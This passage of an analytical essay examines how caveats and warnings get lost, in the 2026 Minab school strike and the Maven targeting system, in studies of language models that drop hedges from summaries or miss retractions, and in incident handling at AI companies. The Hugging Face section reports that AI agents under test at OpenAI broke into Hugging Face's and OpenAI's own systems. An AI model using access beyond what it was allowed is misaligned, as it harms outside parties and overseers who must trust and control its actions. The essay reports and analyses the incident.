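A third claim concerns the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that the US military uses to choose targets and coordinate operations. Maven combines more than 150 sources of data. Bloomberg's sources said that staff entered the Minab site into Maven while the site was still classified as a Guard facility, and that the site emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Preparing a list of proposed targets used to take staff hours, but Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

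Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the attack, had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for data quality, but said that users of such tools often come to rely on them in ways the contract does not describe.

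Both sides could be right. The software may have done everything Palantir promised while staff skipped a check because they thought the software was doing it. Palantir's reply doesn't rule this out. Who is to blame depends on what the company's representatives and the military's trainers told users, which the reports don't cover. Users had people to ask, since some former military officials who now work for Palantir have high-level clearances and are based at Central Command's headquarters.

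This claim is also hard to reconcile with CNN's. If the databases carried prominent warnings, staff did not need Maven to tell them that the data were old. Perhaps commanders saw the warnings and the staff working in Maven did not, or perhaps everybody saw warnings about age but assumed that the software would catch an actual contradiction. The two accounts suggest different remedies. A better warning might not have changed the minds of commanders who read one and ignored it, but if the users never saw a warning, it may be enough to show the date of the last review next to each target on the screen.

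After the strike, Palantir added functions that "re-review underlying intelligence" for anything that would disqualify a target and for inconsistencies that human reviewers might have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. That suggests the check was feasible, though not that Palantir had a duty to supply it earlier. How much it would help in a case like Minab depends on which data it can search. It might detect a playground in a recent picture, but it could not find an analyst's note in a system that Maven cannot access. The check also gives staff a better reason for the belief that some of them held too early.

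O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports a more general complaint from former officials that the AI systems mostly worked as programmed but the people behind them may be unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told him that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many potentially valuable targets as possible. If Feldstein is right, staff were looking for a safeguard in a tool meant mainly for speed.

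### The reviewers who were not there

In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification. The Biden administration then built up teams to reduce harm to civilians. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, describes their programme, which began in 2022 and called for mapping where civilians were in real time and analysing risks more deeply before an attack. About 200 people worked on it, roughly 30 of them at a dedicated centre.

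The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, cut the staff by about 90 percent, to fewer than twenty, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Officials later refilled a few posts to help with the Iran campaign. Turse (2026) adds in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work.

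No one from the civilian-harm teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Bloomberg's sources blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the teams out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory, so planners broke no rule by going without one.

It is unclear whether a review would have saved the school, as Bloomberg also notes. The team would have had a better chance than most reviewers because its job was to look for civilians around a target, whereas the databases in 1999 had failed because the people maintaining them cared about little besides targets. But American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Ten people would have had over a hundred sites each, and might have checked only those where somebody already suspected a problem. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced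 civilian deaths over the previous year. That is plausible for the campaign as a whole, but the claim is weaker for any particular building.

### An inquiry without a published report

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the school strike, according to Bloomberg's sources. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial inquiry pointed to American forces (recalled in Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary finding held the United States responsible, and that outdated targeting data might explain the mistake. President Trump had meanwhile suggested, without evidence, that Iran had done it.

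CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) reports that the military then completed the first two stages of its usual damage assessment within a week but did not order the third, in which analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, go through all the relevant intelligence. Investigators in a separate inquiry interviewed the people involved and sent their findings to Central Command in April. CNN's sources complained that the command had "locked down" the material, although commanders who were still launching strikes could have learned from it.

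An American official gave CNN a different explanation. He said the separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage, because the incident needed an inquiry by people who had no part in the strike. Publication took longer, he said, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of the military. The need for independence is a fair reason to keep Central Command from investigating itself, but it does not explain why the lessons had to stay with a handful of officers at that command.

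In mid-October *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, said that Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold the report at least until after the 3 November elections. A Pentagon official said that the investigation was continuing. Members of Congress had put clauses in both the House and Senate defence bills to force the report's release. On 22 November, 267 days after the strike, the Russian news site 72news still listed the strike's causes among the details the Pentagon had not disclosed. By early December there was no sign that the report had been published.

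The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran concluded in its published findings that American forces had not taken every practicable step to confirm that the target was a military site, and that this was worse than negligence. It found reasonable grounds to conclude that the Minab strike and another American attack on the same day amounted to war crimes. The Department of Defense declined to comment. A White House official had earlier told CNN that the United States does not target civilians, but that does not address the mission's finding about what American forces did to check the target. The analyst's note and the commercial satellite pictures both suggest that a check was feasible.

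The American government was much more open in 1999 than in 2026. Officials briefed reporters three days after the Belgrade bombing, and Tenet and Hamre testified in public after 76 days. The government had a strong diplomatic reason to explain itself, because the dead were citizens of a nuclear power that suspected an intentional attack.

### The promises of 1999

Tenet and Hamre each described changes that were under way or under study. Set beside the reports on Minab, they look like this:

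| Problem in 1999 | Promise or proposal | Reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| News of a moved embassy never reached the databases | Rapid procedures for critical updates; agencies to report every embassy that opens or moves | An analyst's note about the school stayed in an unconnected system |
| Upkeep had a low priority | A higher priority for keeping databases current | Much of the data behind the first targets was more than ten years old |
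| The folder did not say how the CIA had located the building | Hamre suggested describing the method in the folder | Records carried warnings about their age, and commanders set them aside |
| The no-strike system relied on old data | Hamre pledged to correct the failure | Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk, and nobody on it reviewed the site |

The reforms may well have worked for embassies. Tenet's promise that agencies would report new and relocated buildings covered only embassies, and the United States usually has diplomats or allies who can say where an embassy is. It had no embassy staff in Tehran to notice a new school in Minab. Schools are also supposed to be on the no-strike list, but someone has to add them, and nobody in the 1999 testimony took on the job of watching for such changes.

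Unlike the Belgrade folder, the 2026 records came with a caveat. Hamre believed senior officers would have questioned the embassy's location if they had known how the CIA arrived at it. He may have been right about a campaign that struck about a dozen targets a day. But if CNN's sources are right, officers in 2026 with over 1,000 targets to hit in a day read a comparable warning and carried on. Hamre himself said checks must be balanced against the need for efficient wartime operations.

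Haste does not fully explain these errors, because the Belgrade folder had been in preparation for about three weeks and had passed three meetings. In both cases the error was in the record long before the final rush, and the information that could have corrected it was elsewhere in the government. In 2026, an employee who noticed a change could write it down but still had no assured way to get it into the record others would use to draw up a strike list.

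The gap becomes more dangerous as the number of targets grows. According to O'Connor, the total had reached 13,000 by the end of the first month in Iran. If staff misidentified one target in 900, as Hamre thought they had in 1999, about fourteen of those strikes would have hit the wrong kind of building. The real rate could be higher or lower, and nobody outside the Pentagon can calculate it until the Pentagon publishes its inquiries.

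## What AI systems do with caveats and retractions

An officer who must approve a thousand targets in a day cannot read a thousand files. He could have a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, condense each file into a paragraph. Like any other relay in the escalation chain, the model can then pass on a caveat or drop it. Researchers have measured how often models drop caveats, mostly in medical, scientific and news texts. The rates may differ for intelligence reports, though a doctor's "cannot exclude" serves much the same purpose as an analyst's.

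### Summaries that overstate

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for three changes that make a conclusion broader: leaving out how many people or which people it covered, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation. One abstract reported that a diabetes drug had controlled young patients' blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 summarised this as "an effective and safe treatment option".

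Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this sort. When the researchers simply asked for a summary, the number rose to 89 with LLaMA 3.3, 65 with ChatGPT-4o and 46 with DeepSeek. It was 31 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and none of the three Claude models differed significantly from the originals. The researchers also compared the models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with expert summaries of the same articles from a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries.

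Specialists writing for other doctors set a high standard for comparison, and a press office might have done worse. The test is also strict, since a summary fails if a single sentence changes tense. But tense matters in a target file, where "rockets were in the warehouse in March" and "rockets are in the warehouse" could lead to different decisions.

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, measured the loss of doubt more directly. They took 1,200 hospital documents and marked 9,184 findings, each with the words that showed how sure the doctor was, such as "likely", "possible" or "unclear". Three models then summarised the documents for another clinician. In half the runs the instructions also told the model to stick to the source and keep hedged statements hedged. Multiplying the paper's percentages gives the fate of every 100 findings:

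| Model | Told to keep hedges? | Right level of certainty | Stated as fact | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 24 | 23 | 45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 42 | 17 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 23 | 19 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 39 | 15 | 38 |
| gpt-oss-120b | No | 24 | 20 | 47 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | 33 | 17 | 41 |

(The few remaining findings changed in other ways.)

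Without the instruction, the model was almost as likely to state a finding as fact as to keep the doctor's own degree of doubt. The instruction helped, but much of the gain came from findings that the model would otherwise have left out, and only three to six fewer findings in every 100 were stated as fact. These figures are rough, because about a third of the findings were plain negatives such as "no pneumonia", which are not hedges, and reviewers judged the automatic marking correct in 82 percent of the cases they checked.

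The models rarely added doubt, so their errors ran mostly in one direction, like those of Downs's self-interested officials. Career interests can't explain this pattern in models. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that people who rate answers during training prefer confident ones, and Du and colleagues suggest that models learn from texts whose writers had already removed the hedges. Neither team tested its explanation.

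### A constructed example

No model wrote the summaries below. They are invented, but each makes changes of the kinds these two studies counted.

| Stage | Text | Caveats left |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A single source reported rockets in the riverside warehouse. He last visited in March. Lorries seen there in May may be unconnected. | 3 |
| First summary | A source reported rockets in the riverside warehouse, which he last visited in March. Lorries were there in May. | 1 |
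| Second summary | The riverside warehouse holds rockets, and lorries were there in May. | 0 |

Nothing in the first summary is false, though "a source" no longer makes clear that there was only one. The general reads the second summary, which states the claim in the present tense alongside a second fact that seems to support it. The only remaining date is two months after the sighting. He is unlikely to ask how good the source is, because the summary does not mention one. If a captain restores the caveats that evening, the general may still rely on the version he read first, as people tend to do with corrected claims.

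### Summaries of summaries

Studies of longer chains resemble Frederic Bartlett's experiment with the owl that became a cat. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. One text was a news item about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car. After ten round trips through Thai, it was a bus in the text that was fined, for dropping a rock. After 100, a small car received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock.

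Round trips through French did far less damage. In the worst case, a chain that mixed four foreign languages and two models, only about 5 percent of the facts still matched the original after ten rounds. But briefings for generals aren't translated into Thai and back, and the models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters. When models rephrased 30 articles in English instead, factual accuracy still fell, though more steadily.

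One of their side experiments complicates the formula *r*ⁿ, under which a doubt has the same chance of being lost at every relay. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. With the temperature close to zero, accuracy in the French chain slipped in the first two rounds and then held steady. Presumably, once a model has put a text into the wording it tends to produce, it changes little in later rounds. If summaries behave the same way, most of the damage in a chain of identical models happens early, and shortening the chain from six relays to four would do little to prevent it. Low temperature also helped with single summaries, where Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were about three quarters lower at zero than at a common higher setting.

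Chains of models also seem to lose different things from chains of people. Bartlett's participants soon lost names and numbers. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) found that in a 100-step chain of AI agents (models set to work on a task), places, organisations and central figures survived while hedges, quotations and qualifying phrases quickly disappeared, a result it calls "certainty inflation". The remaining text keeps the specific details that make a report look well researched, so readers might be less likely to ask for more than they would with a vague report. Telling the last agent to write for a human reader restored almost nothing, because that agent had never received the missing hedges.

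Some chains of agents do much better. In an earlier experiment, fifteen agents relayed a rumour faithfully. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports a rerun which suggests that they did so because they were told to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". That instruction is a flaw if the aim is to study how agents behave when left alone, but the result is encouraging for designers of briefing systems, who can give their agents the same instruction.

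Yet a similar instruction backfired in Peters and Chin-Yee's study. Telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. They offer an untested explanation, that the instruction works like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant. The difference between the tasks may matter more. An agent retelling a rumour can include everything, but a summary has to leave something out, and a general demand for accuracy doesn't tell the model to keep the caveats. Du and colleagues' instruction specifically mentioned hedged statements, and it helped all three models.

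A better remedy may be to write each summary from the full record rather than from the previous summary. In tests on six models from two providers, *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) found that every model lost information when one agent handed work over to the next, and that most of the loss disappeared when summaries were written this way. In the earlier arithmetic, a doubt then has to survive one relay instead of six, so at 0.8 per relay its chance of arriving rises from 0.26 to 0.8. A single summary can still drop a caveat, however, and every level needs access to the full record, which secrecy rules may not allow.

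### Retracted sources

A retraction is harder for a model to handle than a caveat, because it is often not in the text. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, chose 217 widely discussed papers that journals had retracted or corrected, or that had drawn serious criticism. They gave ChatGPT 4o-mini each title and abstract and asked it 30 times to judge the quality of the research. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the papers received relatively high scores. The researchers then asked the model ten times whether each of 61 claims from retracted papers was true, and about two thirds of the answers were positive.

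ChatGPT was not shown any retraction notices, so this tested what it had learned in training. Its training data ended in October 2023, before some of the retractions, and the main test did not ask about them directly. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, addressed both limitations by asking three newer models, working offline, whether each of 161 papers retracted before October 2023 had been withdrawn. They wrongly answered no for 82 to 88 percent of the papers. When they correctly answered yes, the reasons they gave were often wrong. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes another study, in which researchers gave models a list of references to check and also got unreliable answers.

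The models did well when the retraction notice was attached to the paper. Three papers in Thelwall's comparison set happened to have "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. Given the full texts, the three models got eight of the nine answers right. The sample is tiny, but the result supports Defense HUMINT's fix, begun after the Iraq war, of attaching fabrication notices to the reports themselves. A model that can search the web may also find a notice if it searches for one.

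The originator of a claim can attach a notice to a document, but the notice does not change what a model has already learned from that document. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives the example of a small model, OLMo 3 7B, that confidently repeated a superseded claim despite later corrections to the scientific record. Curveball's reports had influenced the chemical weapons analysts in a similarly untraceable way.

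### Models as checkers

Models could also help find mistakes that people have missed, as Palantir's added functions reportedly did after the Minab strike. Thelwall tested this idea broadly by asking the same three models whether published articles contained "clear errors" in their methods. Gemma 3 reported such errors in at least 97 percent of the articles from every journal, and the other two models reported them in most articles. He checked 30 articles by hand and found two with plausible errors, both too complex for him to be sure. Objections from a checker that flags most articles are as uninformative as warnings from a review office that nearly always predicts an attack.

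AI systems judge uncertainty better when asked narrower questions. Du and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash single sentences from the hospital documents and asked it to rate how certain each one was on a five-level scale. It chose the right level 78 percent of the time, though its own summaries had often stated the same kind of phrase as fact. A second pass that compares each hedge in the original with the summary might therefore catch many of the lost caveats, and the researchers suggest testing checks of this kind. Such a pass would still make mistakes, especially by confusing "probable" with "possible", but that is less dangerous than dropping both.

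### Whether the reader overrules the machine

A reader with his own evidence can sometimes correct a bad summary or recommendation, but he may also be prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than it deserves. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examined incidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and American air defences, and concluded that this bias can lead knowledgeable people into obvious errors.

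*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied automation bias in national security decisions with an experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries. It found a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the first survey who were about the same age and had also been to university.

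Civilians and cadets each had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI system or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could change the answer. In the easier rounds, the picture showed enough to tell when the advice was wrong. After adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, the researchers estimated that civilians followed the AI's wrong advice 18.2 percent of the time and cadets 8.3 percent.

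The cadets also responded to a caveat about testing. Some advice came with a note that the adviser had been extensively tested, and some with a note that testing was still under way. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6 percent of the time when it was still being tested. For civilians the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 percent, so the note made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues credit West Point's training but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The two surveys were also three years apart, and in that time ChatGPT made AI errors much more familiar.

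People can also reject correct advice from a machine. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups in their experiment rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this figure looks doubtful. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, and they counted 1,592 for the civilians. But the 702 civilians had five easy rounds each, with AI advice in 45 percent of them, which would give about 1,580 trials whether or not the AI agreed with the first answer. The reported rejection rate therefore probably includes many people who kept an answer that the AI had just confirmed.

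The cadets could see the contrary evidence on the screen in front of them, which an officer approving a strike often cannot. They also had no commander waiting and no lives at stake. The experiment could not measure what people do when a machine gives no advice, because participants could change an answer only after receiving some. Some of Maven's users may have received no advice from it before the Minab strike.

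## How warnings travel inside AI companies

Companies that build AI models also receive warnings. Their software scans users' conversations for signs of danger, their staff investigate, and a few senior people decide whether to tell anyone outside the company. In three cases at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, outsiders learned of a danger or an intrusion days, weeks or months after the first sign.

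### Tumbler Ridge: a warning that leaders rejected

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of a Canadian teenager who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated what to do, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Some thought she might attack people in real life and urged OpenAI's leaders to alert Canadian police. The leaders decided not to, and OpenAI closed her account. On 10 February 2026 she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school, and then herself.

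OpenAI's rule was to contact the police only about a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. Its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to a Canadian minister that reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning" in the account. The company also said it had to weigh users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a family.

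OpenAI's staff had argued about these reasons long before the attack. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* summarises a later Wall Street Journal report about a meeting in the summer of 2025, where staff from several departments reviewed about ten cases to settle the criteria for referring users. The investigators wanted to refer far more than the usual 15 to 30 a year. The legal team argued for more privacy, reportedly echoing the chief executive, Sam Altman. A Texas teenager in another case had role-played shooting his classmates and uploaded a map of his school. OpenAI did not report him either, and as far as employees know he has not attacked anyone. A reviewer who had only the two teenagers' chats might well have thought the Texas teenager more dangerous than the attacker.

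By the Journal's account, the warning reached people who could act on it, with about eight months to spare. Who made the decision is in dispute. Thirty lawsuits filed on 2 September 2026 allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended calling the police, but that the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, which handles public relations, overruled them. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes one complaint as making this claim "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it but does not claim to know it first-hand. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. He said that the investigators and the legal department both report to him, but in the remarks Bond quotes he did not name who made the decision. If both also reported to him in 2025, he oversaw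 the team that wanted more referrals and the team that wanted more privacy. He could hear both sides, but an investigator who disagreed with him would have needed another way to reach anyone above him.

Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*, reports that the province of British Columbia has also sued, claiming that one call to the police could have prevented the attack. The police had already visited the attacker's home several times over her mental health and had temporarily removed guns from it. They might have taken her chats more seriously than OpenAI did, because they knew about the guns, or they might have treated a call as one more report about a troubled teenager. OpenAI judged the danger from the chats alone, and a company that does this will sometimes withhold information that the police are missing.

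### A new rule and the old cases

In her letter of 26 February 2026, O'Leary also said that OpenAI had relaxed its referral criteria "several months ago". A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company would consider a referral. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would have reported the account it closed in June 2025.

Global News noted that OpenAI has not said exactly when it made the change. If it was before 10 February, the company had a closed case on file that met its new standard for calling the police, and nobody had looked at it again. The new criteria applied to future decisions but left the old ones unchanged, much as Defense HUMINT's notice about the Iraqi exile left his report in the files.

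In March, the Canadian minister Evan Solomon asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, according to Osman (2026) in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. Solomon said that Altman had agreed. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that a company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this when asked.

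OpenAI now refers many more cases to the police, and reported over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison, but the Journal's figure of 15 to 30 a year allows a rough one. The new pace would mean more than 800 referrals a year, at least 26 times as many as before, although the two figures may not count the same kinds of case. Neither figure measures how many of the people referred were dangerous. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that a lower mandatory threshold could harm privacy, and compared it to having Google monitor e-mails and report on them.

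The company was also poorly prepared to contact the police. On 11 February, the day after the attack, OpenAI officials met a provincial government representative to discuss opening an office in Canada. The next day OpenAI asked the province how to reach the federal police. Global News' *Federal government raises concerns over OpenAI safety measures after B.C. tragedy* (2026) reports that the province later complained that OpenAI had not told any member of the government that it might have evidence. The people at the meeting may not have known about the account. But OpenAI still had to ask for a police contact two days after the mass shooting, so it would probably have been slow to find one the previous June as well. O'Leary promised to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police.

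She also disclosed that the attacker had used a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it found this account only after the attacker's name became public. More information may become public, because the province's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to hand over documents the commissioner's office first requested in February. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported at the end of October that the company was contesting the order in court.

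### Hugging Face: a victim and a culprit who did not recognise each other

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack began before anyone at OpenAI knew about it, so no executive had to decide whether to pass on a warning. The difficulty was connecting two sets of facts.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent has attacked it. It has told the police but does not know who is responsible. OpenAI contacts it, apparently to ask whether OpenAI's own data is affected. |
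| 19 July | OpenAI discovers that its agents have broken into one of its own internal systems, and begins cancelling the login credentials involved. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among them and asks Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replies that it already has, and OpenAI realises that the two incidents are the same. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |

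The dates up to 20 July come from Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, and the last date comes from The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that about ten days passed between the attack and OpenAI's confirmation. Going by the published dates, OpenAI spent most of that time discovering the intrusion and linking it to the victim's notice, then made its announcement within about a day of working out what had happened. The ten-day figure is correct, but it could give the impression that OpenAI knew and kept quiet.

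OpenAI had Hugging Face's announcement for four days before it connected the attack with its own agents. Hugging Face could hardly have directed the announcement to OpenAI, because it did not know who had attacked it. The Defense HUMINT official who checked Colin Powell's speech similarly failed to connect the fabrication notice with the speech.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists unexpected agent activity in May and an outage that agents caused in early July, which may have been earlier signs. The dates do not show when anyone recognised these events as warnings, or whether a manager heard about them before the attack.

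Outside reviewers have not examined the days when OpenAI and Hugging Face were exchanging messages. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. The period covered by their 91-page report ended three days before the victim's announcement and a week before OpenAI worked out that it was responsible. That period was sensible for studying how the agents behaved, but it leaves OpenAI as the main source on how quickly it recognised its responsibility.

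Hugging Face handled its own uncertainty well. In a notice on 16 July, it reported access to a limited set of internal data and credentials, and said it was still assessing the effects on customers and partners. It published a fuller reconstruction on 27 July. The blogger Dubach argues that the first notice expressed the right level of certainty for the time. Other companies could act on it eleven days before the full account was ready, and they knew to expect a revision.

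### The Australian Medicare portal

The third case concerns access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to the reported dates, the access happened on 18 June 2026, and OpenAI knew of it in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September. A hearing followed on 6 October.

If those dates are right, the government learned of the access twelve weeks after it happened, and between ten days and nearly six weeks after OpenAI learned of it. The delay after discovery matters most here because OpenAI could have shortened it by writing sooner. A company has good reason to check before it tells a government that someone has been in a health system. But Hugging Face had published a partial notice in July while its investigation continued, and OpenAI could have sent the Australians something similar in August. They could then have begun their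 own checks.

### What California's SB 53 requires

In the Tumbler Ridge case, employees raised a concern and their leaders rejected it. Several laws now give employees of AI companies a protected way to raise some concerns. The most specific is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some of its duties apply only to large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million).

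Its clauses on employees work as follows:

- **Who is covered.** The protection is for employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of "critical safety incidents". It does not extend to contractors or to employees with other jobs.
- **What they may report.** The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk is, roughly, one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
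- **Whom they may tell.** They may go to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The developer may not forbid such reports or punish anyone for making them.
- **Anonymous internal reports.** A large developer must have a reasonable process through which covered employees can report anonymously inside the company. For this, a good-faith belief is enough.
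- **Monthly updates.** The developer must tell the person who made the report, every month, how the investigation stands and what it has done in response.
- **Reports to the top.** Officers and directors must see the reports and the responses at least once a quarter. If a report accuses one of them of wrongdoing, that person does not get it.
- **Retaliation.** An employee who sues has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway.

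Under the quarterly rule, a manager who dislikes a report cannot keep it from the directors. Rodney Rocha at NASA, who did not send his e-mail about *Columbia* because he would not bypass his superiors, might have used a channel like this. The monthly update also gives the reporter some evidence that somebody has read the report. The intelligence services got no such evidence for their notices on Iraq.

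But the law would have done little for the OpenAI employees who wanted to call the Canadian police. It was not yet in force, the attack they feared would probably have fallen below its threshold of 50 casualties, and its list of outside recipients includes no foreign police force. Most importantly, an anonymous channel helps employees whom nobody will listen to, but the leaders had already heard this warning and decided against calling the police.

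SB 53 also requires the developer itself to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, and includes a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face would have to count as that kind of deception to be reportable, and lawyers could dispute whether it does.

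### Europe and New York

From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the European Union's AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower directive of 2019 to violations of the Act, which has no whistleblower procedure of its own. The directive protects far more people than SB 53 does, including contractors, former employees, job applicants and shareholders. They can report inside the company or go straight to a public authority, and the European AI Office has run an online tool for such reports since November 2025. The directive also protects people who go public if they have reasonable grounds to think the public is in imminent danger, or if the authorities have not acted in time.

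In Europe, however, the person reporting must have information about a violation of the law, while SB 53 also covers a sufficiently grave danger even when no rule has been broken. California may therefore be better for an engineer who thinks a lawful product is dangerous, but a contractor who finds a breach is better off in Europe.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has no section on whistleblowers, so employees there depend on the state's general labour law. It does require large developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

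| Channel | Who reports | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, internal process | A covered employee | An update every month; officers and directors informed every quarter |
| SB 53, incident report | The developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| EU whistleblower directive | Almost anyone with a work connection | Acknowledgement within 7 days, then feedback within 3 months |
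| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (voluntary) | The developer | 2 to 15 days depending on the harm; 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | The developer | 72 hours |

### The companies' own policies

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, after former employees had complained that the company's secrecy agreements discouraged them from talking to regulators. The policy lets employees report concerns to managers, the legal or personnel departments, or an anonymous hotline. It also confirms their right to go to government agencies and forbids retaliation.

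Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built its channel for warnings around its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety commitments. In the October 2024 version, it promised that staff could anonymously report possible violations to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. Reports about that officer's own conduct could go to members of the board. This solves a problem with Israel's postwar rule for intelligence officers, whose dissents went to the head of the corps even when they disagreed with him.

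Google DeepMind appears to rely on the general code of conduct of its parent company, Alphabet. The code offers a helpline and forbids retaliation, but it has to cover bribery and harassment as well as AI safety. An employee worried about a model's test results might not think to turn to it.

All these policies do more to protect the person who reports a concern than to get the report to the right person. An employee who reads them learns that he may speak up and that nobody may punish him for it, but not who can halt a release at short notice.

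### Corrections and urgent doubts

The channels for employees carry reports of danger or rule-breaking, but many important corrections involve neither. Suppose an engineer at an AI company discovers a bug in a test that her team ran in March. The test had cleared a model for release. Nobody lied, and the model may be safe, but the test is no longer evidence that it is.

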